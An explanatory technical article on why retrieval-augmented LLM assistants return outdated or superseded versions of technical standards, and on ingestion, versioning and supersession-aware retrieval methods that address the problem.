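# How retrieval-augmented LLM assistants handle outdated, conflicting and revised technical standards

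## How technical standards change and how an assistant searches them

A technical standard is a document that lays down how people should build, test or describe something, so that parts from different makers fit together or a product meets a safety requirement. The organisations that issue, adopt or officially interpret standards are called standards bodies. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and 3GPP writes the specifications for mobile networks. The volume is large and growing. 3GPP's specifications came to 59,258 pages in Release 8, its first 4G release, and 195,752 pages in Release 18, by the count of Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*

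Few engineers can read that much to settle one question, so companies and researchers have built assistants that do the searching. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents, the knowledge base, for passages relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer from them. An answer can quote its source word for word and still be wrong, because a newer document may have replaced the source, another document may contradict it, or the authority in charge of the case may apply it differently.

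### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program extracts the text of each document and cuts it into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, a fairly small neural network, turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The embeddings go into an index.

When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into an embedding. The index returns the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, known as the top-k. The program pastes these chunks into the language model's prompt with the question, and the language model receives nothing else from the knowledge base.

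"Closest" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the chunk's embedding d:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let the question's embedding be q = (3, 4), which has length 5. Chunk A comes from a withdrawn version of a standard and has the embedding (6, 8). Chunk B is the same clause as reworded in the current version, and its embedding is (4, 3). Chunk C is about something else and has the embedding (4, −3).

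- A: (3·6 + 4·8) / (5·10) = 50/50 = 1
- B: (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- C: (3·4 − 4·3) / (5·5) = 0

Only direction affects the score, so A scores a perfect 1 even though its numbers are twice the question's. The formula has no term for a date, and with k = 1 the language model would receive only A, the withdrawn text.

El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, built an assistant of this kind for the binding international rules on the use of radio frequencies. They tried several chunk sizes and values of k. With 700-word chunks and k = 7, the assistant retrieved the right material about 97% of the time, and it did clearly worse with chunks of 150 or 300 words. On multiple-choice questions drawn from the regulations, GPT-4o (now an old model) got 59.0% right unaided and 70.9% with retrieval. Pasting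 in the full documents without any search raised the score only to 59.6%.

Retrieval helped a lot, but the questions came from the regulations themselves, so the test can't show what happens when two versions of a rule are both in the index. El Kassimi and colleagues write that new editions "can simply be indexed without retraining". The language model indeed needs no retraining, but the old edition stays in the index until somebody removes it.

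Other assistants modify the plain design because it doesn't suit standards well. Clauses constantly refer to other clauses, and embeddings tend not to preserve the exact keywords that can determine what a requirement means. *Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses about 50 standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It adds keyword search and links each section to its parent section and to whatever it cites. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for three railway specifications, one of them 701 pages long. The assistant displays the retrieved chunks beside each answer so that engineers can check it. They need to, since testers gave the lowest of four ratings to 44% of the first version's answers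 and 30% of the second's.

*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a standard with engineering drawings, the US manual on traffic signs and signals. The assistant indexes the individual signs inside the manual's 485 figures. It also labels every text chunk as Standard, Guidance, Option or Support, and ranks binding rules above advice when both are about equally relevant. Each chunk is also labelled with its page, its section and any figure or table, but not with a date. The missing date does no harm as long as the knowledge base is one edition of one manual.

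### How a standard changes

An edition is one published version of a standard. Under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, a revision produces a new edition. An amendment changes part of the standard and leaves the rest in force, so the reader needs both texts. The Directives allow two separate amendments to an edition, and a third change requires a new edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) allows three amendments to a European standard and requires each "to be read in conjunction with" the standard it alters. A European standard may therefore be spread over four documents, and the newest may be irrelevant to the question asked.

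Corrections are narrower and may only repair an accidental error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, not update outdated content. The committee's secretariat proposes a correction, and the Office of the CEO at ISO or the IEC decides whether to issue it. ISO/IEC publish each correction both as a corrigendum that lists the changes and as a corrected version of the same edition. One edition can thus exist in two wordings, and a knowledge base may well contain both. Committees can also post clarifications on the ISO or IEC website to explain how to apply a document, but these may not alter any requirement. Finally, a committee can withdraw a document that it no longer considers valid.

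A standard's age is a poor guide to whether it is still current. Each ISO or IEC document has a stability date, which ends the period in which users can expect it to stay unchanged. For a first edition, that date can be up to five years after publication. At review, the committee can confirm the text for up to twelve more years, and it can do this any number of times. A standard published in 2027 could be confirmed in 2032 and stay unchanged until the end of 2044, or the committee could decide in 2028 to revise it.

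When CEN approves a new European standard, it sets a date of withdrawal, the deadline for national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting national standards, including their own versions of the previous European edition. This transition period is usually six months, but CEN allows up to three years in exceptional cases, for instance to let industry convert in an orderly way, according to its 2020 guidance page *Date of withdrawal*. Standards that only work together can form a package with a common withdrawal date. CENELEC has a similar practice for some multi-part standards, where the old parts get a withdrawal date only once the last part has been revised.

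Under European law, products that follow certain standards have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission decides when an old edition stops conferring this presumption, while the standards body CEN decides separately when to withdraw the edition. CEN can therefore withdraw an edition that still confers the presumption, or keep one that no longer does.

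References between standards also keep old editions in use. A dated reference names an edition and, in the wording ISO/IEC use, "only the edition cited applies". An undated reference gives only the standard's number or title and points to the latest edition with any amendments. oneM2M, which writes specifications for connected devices, has the same rule but calls the two kinds "specific" and "non-specific". Part 1 of the 2026 Directives contains both. It requires drafts to conform to Part 2, with no year given, but one passage reproduced by JSA (2026), the Japanese Standards Association, refers to "Part 2:2021, 3.1.1". If ISO and IEC publish a new Part 2, the undated references will point to it, while this one will still point to the 2021 text.

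### RFCs, 3GPP Releases and Approved Documents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes most internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The text of an RFC never changes after publication. A later RFC can replace or amend it, and lists the numbers of the affected RFCs in a header line that begins "Obsoletes" or "Updates" (Ginoza, Mahoney and Russo, 2025, draft *RFC Style Guide*).

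An RFC that "obsoletes" an older one replaces it entirely, according to an IETF draft on the subject, but the old content may still be good. For example, a participant in the mailing-list thread *"Obsoleting" a perfectly valid document* describes a revision of RFC 7049, which defines a compact data format called CBOR. The revision formally obsoletes RFC 7049 while "keeping full compatibility of the interchange format", so an assistant that answered from the old text would often be right about the format.

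"Updates" has a less clear meaning. A draft statement for the IESG, the IETF's steering group, lists past uses of the word, citing IESG notes that mention bug fixes, optional extensions and "additional information". Under that draft, the header formally means only that readers should be aware of the newer RFC. Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2023), in *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, proposed clearer labels because the existing one causes confusion.

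The "Updates" header appears in the new document. The old RFC gets an "Updated by" tag in the catalogue, but its text doesn't change, so a program that indexes only the old file finds no sign of the update. The remedy is an amendment record, which lists which document replaced or changed which, and from what date. The raw material for such a record already exists. IETF's *Header Field Registry Maintenance* (2026), a July draft, uses every "Updates" line in the series to find the documents in force that modify a given definition, though it combines these lines with a second kind of evidence.

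3GPP, by contrast, maintains several Releases at the same time. A Release is a set of specifications with an agreed range of features, and the first part of a version number shows which Release a text belongs to. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022) is marked version 17.1.0 on its cover, so it belongs to Release 17. The cover also lists two document numbers for the same text, ETSI TR 121 900 and 3GPP TR 21.900.

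Every substantive change goes through a Change Request. This is a standard form with the reason for the change, a summary, the consequences of not approving it, and the old and new wording in tracked changes. Dong and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 approved ones. A letter marks the category:

| Category | Purpose of the Change Request |
|---|---|
| A | keeps a specification consistent with a change in an earlier Release |
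| B | adds a feature |
| C | modifies how a feature works |
| D | makes an editorial change |
| F | corrects an error |

Category A Change Requests, or "mirrors", exist because a fault in one Release is often also in the next. According to *The 3GPP machine*, a guide to the procedure, the plenary approves the main request and its mirrors together to keep the Releases consistent. A frozen Release can still be given essential corrections, but a closed one cannot be changed. DeepSpecs, a question-answering system for 3GPP, searches Change Requests alongside the specifications.

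A higher version number does not always mean new content. The change history of 3GPP's working-methods report lists versions 9.0.0 and 10.0.0 as upgrades "without technical change", and a later entry corrects how the editors carried out an earlier Change Request. An engineer who maintains Release 15 equipment needs the newest version whose number starts with 15, regardless of what Release 18 contains.

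The UK's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting building regulations, change through successive amendments. The current edition of Approved Document B, which covers fire safety in England, dates from 2019. The government amended it in 2020, 2022 and 2025, and has published further changes that take effect on 30 September 2026 and 2 September 2029. The 2026 change calls for a second staircase in new blocks of flats with a storey 18 metres or more above ground. Developers who applied for approval before that change takes effect may follow the earlier guidance if they start work in time. Two neighbouring sites under construction in 2027 could therefore correctly follow different versions.

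### Three problems that the newest document does not settle

The document in force is the one that governs a matter on the date and in the place the question is about. An assistant can miss it in three ways, and preferring the newest document does not properly fix any of them.

An assistant may answer from a superseded document, one that a later document has replaced as of a given date. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 how long ISO's members have to vote on a proposal for new work. The 2024 Directives give twelve weeks and the 2026 edition gives eight, so a chunk from 2024 produces a wrong answer. Preferring the newest edition fixes this, but in August it would have produced a wrong answer, because the 2026 edition was online but not yet in effect. The new edition went online on 1 July. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026) warned Japanese committee members that it would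 take effect only on 5 October and that the 2024 edition was still on the website. A letter from Rossi, ISO's director for standardization and technical policy, told committees to keep applying the old rules until then.

Two documents can contradict each other even though neither has replaced the other. CEN's website has a mild example. According to its 2020 guidance page, the Commission may use the date of withdrawal as the date when an old edition stops conferring presumption of conformity, but under the 2026 regulations the two dates are unrelated. Choosing the newer document works here because it also has more authority. If CEN reissued the guidance page next month with that sentence left in, the same rule would select the less authoritative document. In other cases, both documents are valid. CEN-CENELEC allow competing Technical Specifications, a type of document below a full European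 standard, with alternative test methods for the same thing, so dropping the older one would hide a valid option.

A European standard has the same core text in every member country, but it may list special national conditions. CEN-CENELEC define these as national characteristics or practices that cannot change even over a long period, and give electrical earthing as an example. Two electricians in different countries can therefore need different answers from the same edition. An assistant has to know where the installation is to choose between those answers, because comparing dates won't help.

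## Ingesting standards and keeping the knowledge base current

An assistant can choose between two editions, or between two countries' conditions, only if somebody has added both to the knowledge base with the right labels. Engineers call this work ingestion, and it runs from when a standards body publishes new text until that text is searchable and the old text is no longer retrieved by mistake.

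Most published tests of the difficult steps use statutes rather than standards. Statutes change in much the same way as standards, since legislatures usually amend a law by publishing instructions for altering the older text. Researchers can also copy statutes freely, which they often can't do with standards.

### From publication to index

A program first has to detect that something has changed, and it can easily miss a change by monitoring the wrong page. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that new German rules on telecommunications privacy took effect on 14 May 2024 but were still missing from the government's free law website on 30 July 2025. The paper also describes a 2019 ruling that banned evening matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, based on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier.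 It is safer to monitor the place where changes appear first, such as an official gazette or a standards body's list of new publications.

The program then downloads the file from the publisher and computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one byte of the file changes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) does this for 111 Indian regulatory documents on rooftop solar power and lists each file's issuer, dates and source address. If the hash still matches later, nobody has altered the file since the download, though it could have been a forgery from the start.

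Files with different hashes can contain the same text. IEC and ISO's *Copyright* (2020), a brochure for buyers, shows a sample licence line with the buyer's name, an order number and the download date. If every purchased PDF carries such a line, two colleagues who buy the same edition will get files with different hashes. The pipeline therefore needs a second hash, computed from the extracted text without that line.

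The next step is to label each document with its identifier, its edition, the date it takes effect and the places where it applies. This is easy for French tax law because the official law service gives programs every version of an article, with a start date, an end date and a status such as "repealed" or "not yet in force". Each article has a permanent identifier, and each version has its own identifier under it. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions this way for *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, including 94 of a single article on tax-exempt income and some that won't take effect until 2031.

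Many standards come only as PDFs, so a program has to find the labels in the text, often with a language model. Prior and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for German gazettes and told it in the prompt that a date of entry into force always exists and that it must never leave the field empty. That may suit an experiment on statutes, but a model that can't leave the field empty will guess a missing date, and the guess will look the same as a printed one. For standards, it is better to let the model leave the field empty and have a person fill it in.

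A single country or date label for a whole file is often too coarse. A European standard with special national conditions contains text for several countries, so each chunk should have its own country label. Each chunk should also have its own effective date, because changes to one document can take effect in stages, as with Approved Document B.

Five of the 148 gazettes that Prior and colleagues gathered contained amendments that took effect before they were published. A knowledge base should therefore record both when each text began to apply and when the knowledge base received it. If an amendment arrives in June but applies from April, an engineer can then see that the assistant gave the old limit in May because the amendment had not yet arrived.

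The program must also link the new document to whatever it replaces or amends. Shah and colleagues used an AI pipeline to extract 186 such links from their solar rules, each running from an old clause to the clause that changes it. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 34 links. They confirmed 25, found the wrong relation in 4, and judged that the other 5 involved no change, so about a quarter of the sample was wrong. A link that wrongly records a replacement is especially harmful because it removes valid text from the assistant's answers. The check couldn't find links that the pipeline had missed, and such gaps are common in amendment records.

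After that, the program cuts the new text into chunks, computes their embeddings and retires the old chunks. A common mistake is to update the document but leave some of its old chunks in the index. For example, if the first version of a file produced 120 numbered chunks and the corrected version produces 112, a program that overwrites chunks by number will leave old chunks 113 to 120 in place, and they will keep turning up in answers. Labeling every chunk with its document version and switching the whole version at once prevents this. Cymbler and colleagues store each version under its own identifier, so running their import twice gives the same result as running it once.

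If the operator changes the embedding model, the program has to embed the entire knowledge base again. Different models assign numbers in unrelated ways, so the program can't compare a question embedded by one with chunks embedded by another.

### Checks before a document goes live

A validation step can catch many of these errors before users see the new chunks.

| What to check | How it goes wrong | Sensible response |
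|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An amendment arrives without the standard it alters, or a two-column page comes out with its lines mixed up | Hold the document until the text is whole |
| Duplicates | One edition arrives twice, or a new edition looks like a copy of the old one | Drop only exact copies of the text |
| Dates | The effective date is blank, or there is a period with no edition in force | Ask a person |
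| Replacement links | A link leads to a document that is not in the knowledge base, or two links form a loop | Add a placeholder for the missing document, and break the loop by hand |
| Test questions | An answer changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change | Block the release until somebody has explained the difference |

Text can also be lost after the file has arrived intact. Cymbler and colleagues originally passed only the first 6,000 characters of each tax article to the language model, which cut off the figure that answered the question in a handful of long articles. They now send the opening and the most relevant passages, up to 8,000 characters, and check that this text includes the right figure.

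Duplicates are hard to distinguish from revisions. RFC 6312 and RFC 6342 have the same title and nearly the same abstract and appeared a month apart, but the second replaced the first. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured this problem on 98 pairs of short statements. Statements that contradicted the original had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that only reworded it. This makes sense, since changing port "8000" to "8080" is a smaller edit than rewriting the sentence. Even at the best threshold, a third of the pairs classified as duplicates by similarity were not duplicates. A pipeline that discards near-copies will sooner or later discard a new edition. It can also check new text for contradictions with stored documents, but that takes more than a similarity score.

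The date check should look for gaps between editions. A gap arises if a program ends the old edition on the day the new one is published but starts the new one on the day it takes effect. The 2026 ISO/IEC Directives were published on 1 July and took effect on 5 October, so this error would have left the knowledge base with no edition in force for 96 days. A question in August would have got no answer, or the wrong one if the program fell back on the newest file. Two editions can both be usable during a CEN transition period, so the pipeline should flag an overlap for review and not reject it automatically.

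The test questions also need dates. For example, ISO's voting period for new work became shorter when the 2026 Directives took effect. A test with only the old period as its expected answer would mark the assistant wrong for correctly giving the new one.

Generating a list of the answers that ought to change is helpful. Cymbler and colleagues wrote a program that compares consecutive versions of each tax article and lists every rate or threshold that changed, with the date and the old and new values. People then wrote the questions. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, instead used a language model to write 697 questions and answers about changes in German statutes. Legal experts accepted 312. They rejected some because the change was only editorial, and others because the old and new versions led to the same result.

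Answer keys made by AI need checking too. In the solar study, people disagreed with the AI-built key on 18 of 60 cases. In the disagreements that Shah and colleagues examined, the key was based on a single rule and left out a second clause, often in a newer document.

### Controls proposed for drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers already have to validate their computer systems. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, a September 2026 interview in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch discusses extending those practices to RAG. (GxP refers to the "good practice" rules on making and testing medicines.) He argues that GAMP 5, an established industry guide to such validation, already applies in full.

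Testers normally compare a system's output with a fixed expected result, but a language model may word its answer differently each time. Köllisch compares this variation to that in visual product inspection, which manufacturers validate statistically. He also wants controls at every stage from data selection to the finished answer, including a register of approved model versions, role-based access rights, security oversight of each connected data source, and audit records that link every answer to its original source.

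Köllisch emphasizes change control, in which staff assess and approve a change before it goes live. If a company treated a new edition of a standard as such a change, nobody could add a file to the index unnoticed. However, the assistant would keep answering from the old edition until staff approved the new one. This does no harm if the publisher leaves enough time before the new edition takes effect, as ISO did in 2026, and the company starts work on the day of publication.

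These are a consultant's recommendations, not trial results, but the audit record is worth keeping. To explain an answer a year later, an operator needs the question, the date and place the assistant assumed, the chunks it retrieved, the version and hash of each document, and the versions of both models.

### Why the current edition is often missing

A publisher's licence can keep the current edition of a standard out of a company's knowledge base even when the ingestion pipeline works perfectly. ISO prohibits unauthorised copying, scanning or distribution of its publications. Under its *Terms and conditions of sale*, downloading or using a publication means accepting a licence agreement. The sample line in the buyers' brochure reads "Single user licence only, copying and networking prohibited." A shared index for a whole department is hard to reconcile with that wording, although IEC and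 ISO invite buyers with other uses in mind to ask.

Several standards bodies restrict the use of their documents in AI tools. ISO tells its committees not to enter its copyrighted works into free, public or unlicensed AI tools. The International Society of Automation prohibits entering its standards into any AI tool and will suspend the access of licensees who do so. IICRC (2026), which publishes standards for cleaning and restoration work, instructs the people who write them not to use prompts that contain any wording from its draft or published documents.

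The Open Group is an industry consortium for IT standards. Its *Copyrights* notice bans training on its content without written permission, and separately bans using the content in connection with AI tools that generate text. The second ban would apply to a RAG system even if its model only reads the text and doesn't learn from it.

Compliance software companies have found ways to work within such limits. ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information-security standards, keeps tables that contain only the number and short title of each control, for example "ISO 27001 A.5.1". These tables can direct a user to the right control, but the wording of the requirement has to come from elsewhere. The company says it buys updated editions as they come out. According to its *Legal Notice*, Formalize licenses ISO and IEC text and displays it to subscribers. They may not share it outside their organisation,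 and a clause headed "No Derivative Databases" restricts what they can build from it. Subscribers who want to load the text into their own index should ask first.

Price also keeps old editions in use. A team that bought a standard in 2018 still has the PDF and doesn't have to buy the next edition. Its assistant will quote the 2018 text for as long as the file stays in the knowledge base.

A simple precaution is to store a placeholder for every current edition that the company doesn't have, with its number, date and status. The assistant can then warn the user when the text it quotes is out of date. ISMS Copilot, a vendor, argues that control numbers and short titles are facts without substantial copyright protection. This isn't a court ruling, but storing a catalogue entry clearly carries less copyright risk than storing the full text.

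Licences probably also influence which standards researchers study. ETSI, 3GPP and the US traffic-sign authorities let anyone download their documents, and published assistants use documents from all three. Tests on free documents may not be a good guide to how an assistant will handle a company's paid ones, where the most likely fault is that the right edition is missing.

### Machine-readable standards

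Much of the work of ingestion is recovering information the publisher already has, such as which edition a text belongs to and what it replaces, because the publisher delivers a file laid out for human readers. IEC and ISO's *SMART*, a brochure from before 2025, describes most of their documents as "human-readable only". Their SMART programme, short for "Standards Machine Applicable Readable and Transferable", is meant to change this.

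CEN and CENELEC's *SMART Standards* describes a European project along the same lines. The project aims for Level 3 of a scale that the IEC developed and ISO and the European bodies have adopted. An ordinary PDF is at Level 1, while Level 3 lets a program pick out individual parts of the content, such as a single requirement. CEN and CENELEC want the committees to maintain this extra digital content as they write the standard, so that users no longer have to copy, paste and restructure the content themselves.

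For an assistant, the most useful additions would be machine-readable effective dates and replacement links. The IETF already provides the links in its structured index of RFCs, and Shah and colleagues took 48 replacements from it for their experiments without labelling anything by hand. If the SMART formats carry the same information, the extraction errors in Shah and colleagues' solar study would mostly disappear for ISO and IEC standards. The licence limits would remain, since copyright covers structured files as well as PDFs.

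### Merging amendments into one text

A search can miss an amendment even when the pipeline has labelled it correctly. Prior, Hof and colleagues give a simplified example from the German Civil Code. In the original text, volunteer board members who receive no more than 3,000 euros a year are liable only for intentional or grossly negligent acts. An amendment replaces "3,000" with "5,000". A search about the liability of volunteers will find the original sentence but may well miss the amendment, which mentions neither volunteers nor liability.

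The obvious way to handle an amendment is to merge it into the text it amends, producing a consolidated version. Programs did this long before language models, at least when the input was clean. According to Prior and colleagues, a Japanese system from 2008 reached 99.47% accuracy on structured files using sixteen text patterns. A Greek system working from inconsistent PDFs reached 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) describes a tool that turns each amending text into a small computer program, which then edits the target law. This design suits consolidation because the instructions should be applied exactly as written, without interpretation.

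Prior and colleagues tried a language model instead. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the old text of a provision and the amendment, and compared its output with the consolidated text on the government's website, ignoring differences in spacing. The tests covered 908 amended provisions in four German codes, along with 117 chains of successive amendments.

| Code | Exact matches, single amendment | Exact matches, chain of amendments |
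|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 75.9% | 28.7% |
| Civil Code | 59.3% | 55.6% |
| Commercial Code | 52.8% | 27.0% |
| Income Tax Act | 30.2% | 2.4% |
| All four | 50.3% | 20.5% |

The average chain had 2.79 amendments. If each amendment were applied correctly half the time, independently of the others, about 15% of chains would be exact, so the observed 20.5% is roughly what compounding errors would produce. One mistake can also cause the next, since a later amendment may refer to words that an earlier one should have inserted.

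A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact matches and found that about half were cosmetic or had little effect, but 36 changed the meaning of the section and another 12 affected people's rights in a major way. If that sample is typical, close to a quarter of all single amendments came out with a serious error. Standard measures of text similarity didn't reveal this, and the average score on one of them was about 0.97 for both single amendments and chains. Such a measure could also miss a wrong limit value in a technical standard, because the wrong value may differ from the right one by a single digit.

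These figures probably understate what today's models can do, because GPT-4.1-mini was a small model in 2025 and some of the errors came from badly extracted PDFs, especially for the tax code. A person would still need to compare a merged text with the amendment before adding it to a knowledge base. The merged text is also very likely a derivative work. IICRC prohibits using AI to make derivative works from its documents, and ISA does too unless its chief executive agrees in writing.

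### Deleting old editions or keeping them

When a new edition takes effect, the simplest policy is to delete the old one so that the assistant can't quote it. Yadav's paper has the best evidence for at least removing old text from the search. That evidence comes from MemStrata, a system that stores facts for AI agents.

MemStrata tries to reduce each incoming sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. In "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds", the subject is the setting and the object is 1800. The program then looks for a stored fact with the same subject and relation. If it finds none, it stores the new fact. If it finds one with the same object, it treats the sentence as a duplicate. If the object differs, the new fact replaces the old one, which gets an end date and a pointer to its successor and no longer appears in search results. The rule uses no similarity score or language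 model, so the same input always gives the same result.

Yadav tested this on four sets of 20 to 30 paired statements about software. The statements in each pair differed only in the value that had changed, so only the order of arrival showed which was current. Plain RAG retrieved both. When it had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, depending on the set, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata. The 15% came from software version numbers, where a model can guess that the higher number is newer. When allowed to decline, plain RAG gave fewer stale answers but was right only 20% to 47% of the time, while MemStrata was right 95% to 100% of the time. On facts that never changed, the two systems scored about the same.

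The tests were small and used one 7-billion-parameter model, and Yadav develops the product. Two features of the rule matter more for standards. First, it treats whatever arrives last as current, so loading older editions after the current ones would make the system treat the older ones as current. Second, it depends on reducing sentences to subject, relation and object. That worked for about 97% of the tidy test sentences but only about 44% of messier ones, and few clauses in a standard are as tidy as a timeout setting. The rule would also treat different values in Releases 15 and 18 of a 3GPP specification as one replacing the other, unless the subject included the Release.

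MemStrata keeps all old facts with their dates instead of deleting them, so that someone could later ask what was true at a given time, although Yadav hasn't tested that use.

Cymbler and colleagues show that an assistant can rarely answer questions about past dates correctly if old versions are deleted outright. The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, so an assistant that holds only current texts will find the right article for a question about 2018 but give the wrong rate. In their test of 209 questions about past dates, such an assistant never retrieved the applicable version, and eleven language models answered an average of 2.7% of the questions correctly. With dated versions in the index, the average was 98.3%.

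Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast partly reflects their choice of questions. The answers no longer appeared in the current text, so a store without old versions couldn't return them. The 98.3% figure is more informative. Their program searches for the right article and then picks the version by date, so it doesn't have to tell near-identical versions apart by similarity. It indexes only the first, middle and last version of each article but can retrieve any of them. The questions made this easier by stating the date, and most also named the article.

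The German questions from Prior, Schultz and Grabmair are closer to what a user might ask, because they describe events and leave the assistant to work out which law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, which was unlawful until August of that year. On such single-provision questions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time unaided, 64% with web search, and about 80% when the search covered only provisions valid on the date of the events. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, 47% and 73% in the same three conditions. Web search did noticeably worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, so the open web is a poor substitute for a company's own archive.

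How often old text matters depends on who is asking. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of 1,670 questions based on Thai legal decisions, 71% of the questions cite at least one provision that has since been amended or repealed. Legal decisions concern past events, so that share is surely higher than it would be for a designer starting a new product. It may be closer to 71% for an engineer who maintains a twenty-year-old plant or investigates an accident.

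Sometimes an old version adds nothing because the current text restates its values. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) includes the German rules on how many operations of a given kind a hospital must perform each year. The current text still states that the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery was 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024, so programs written from it did exactly as well as programs written from the text of the year in question. A knowledge base could safely store only the latest edition of a standard that restated its earlier limits in this way, but an ISO revision normally just replaces the old value.

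Keeping old editions with validity dates, and hiding them unless a question calls for them, is therefore better than deleting them. This gives most of the protection Yadav measured and preserves the answers Cymbler and colleagues needed. Validity dates alone don't always determine which version applies. Usually it is the one in force when the relevant events took place, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) points to exceptions in which a newer provision governs earlier events, for instance to fill a gap in the old law. The English building rule does the reverse, letting an older version govern later work if the developer applied in time. The knowledge base has to store such transitional rules along with the dates.

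A retrieval system has to hide old editions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) warns that a store of whole-document snapshots returns near-duplicates unless a filter removes versions from the wrong dates. Yadav found that when MemStrata kept every old statement searchable, its average accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain RAG.

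## Why relevance search returns superseded documents

Unless the system filters out old editions, a search will keep returning them, because cosine similarity compares wording and doesn't account for whether a text is still in force. This causes problems whether the old and new texts use almost the same words or very different ones.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the first case using real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The knowledge base held every version of each fact as a short statement. Each question named the person or organisation and asked for the current value. Ordinary embedding search ranked the current version first for 46.4% of the 468 questions and an outdated version first for 53.0%.

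An RFC that replaces another with the same title usually repeats much of the old abstract. Shah and colleagues found a median text similarity of 0.80 between the old and new abstracts, where 1 means identical. When an RFC only amended another, the median similarity between their abstracts was 0.17.

### A software fix that ranks 420th

*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) studies replacement documents that use different words from the question. In the opening example, an engineer asks whether the "prototype pollution" vulnerability in lodash, a popular JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The collection contains 2,300 documents, some announcing vulnerabilities and others new software versions.

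The vulnerability notice closely matches the query because it mentions lodash and prototype pollution. It also states that no fix is available. A release note published two months later announced that version 4.17.12 fixed the flaw, but it ranks 420th by embedding similarity because it is about a release and a version number. An assistant that gives its language model only the top five documents will include the notice but not the release note, and will probably answer that no fix exists.

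### The set of documents a search should return

Bacellar gives each document a date, a text and a subject, such as a software package and a vulnerability number. A later document replaces an earlier one if they share a subject and a rule allows the later document's type to replace the earlier one's. If y replaces x, written x ⇝ y, and z replaces y, then z also replaces x.

The closure of a set A consists of A plus every document that replaces one of its members:

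$$\operatorname{cl}(A)=A\cup\{y:\ x\rightsquigarrow y\ \text{for some}\ x\in A\}$$

The active frontier of a set S consists of the members that no other member replaces:

$$\operatorname{front}(S)=\{x\in S:\ \text{there is no}\ y\in S\ \text{with}\ x\rightsquigarrow y\}$$

Ordinary search returns A_k(q), the k documents most similar to the question q. Bacellar's target is front(cl(A_k(q))). To compute it, a program adds to those k documents everything that replaces any of them, then drops everything that has been replaced.

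An invented collection of five documents shows the difference. The question is how much current may leak from a portable heater.

| Document | Content | Replaces | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2012 heater standard | – | 0.90 |
| D2 | Guide to measuring leakage current | – | 0.80 |
| D3 | 2018 heater standard | D1 | 0.70 |
| D4 | 2025 standard for all heating appliances, with the limits in a table | D3 | 0.40 |
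| D5 | Standard on noise from fan heaters | – | 0.30 |

With k = 2, the steps are:

- Replacement relation: D1 ⇝ D3 and D3 ⇝ D4, and therefore D1 ⇝ D4
- Ordinary search: A₂(q) = {D1, D2}
- Closure: cl({D1, D2}) = {D1, D2, D3, D4}
- Active frontier: front({D1, D2, D3, D4}) = {D2, D4}

Ordinary search gives the language model the 2012 limit, while the target set gives it the 2025 limit. The replacement links bring D4 into the target set regardless of its low similarity. A program can't compute the closure without an amendment record.

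### When a retrieved set counts as correct

A question scores 1 on Bacellar's measure, temporal compliance accuracy (TCA), if the retrieved documents yield the right answer and include at least one replacement for each superseded document among them. Otherwise it scores 0. The second requirement catches right answers that rest on an outdated source.

If a search ranks purely by similarity and k or more documents outscore the governing one, the governing document can't be among the top k results, so TCA is zero. In the heater example three documents outscore D4, so TCA is zero for k = 1, 2 and 3. The problem gets worse as a knowledge base grows, because each added document might outscore the governing one.

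Bacellar also proves that a retrieved set has a TCA of 1 exactly when it meets two conditions. It must contain the whole active frontier, and every superseded document in it must come with a replacement. For the heater question:

- {D1, D2, D3} fails, because D4 is missing.
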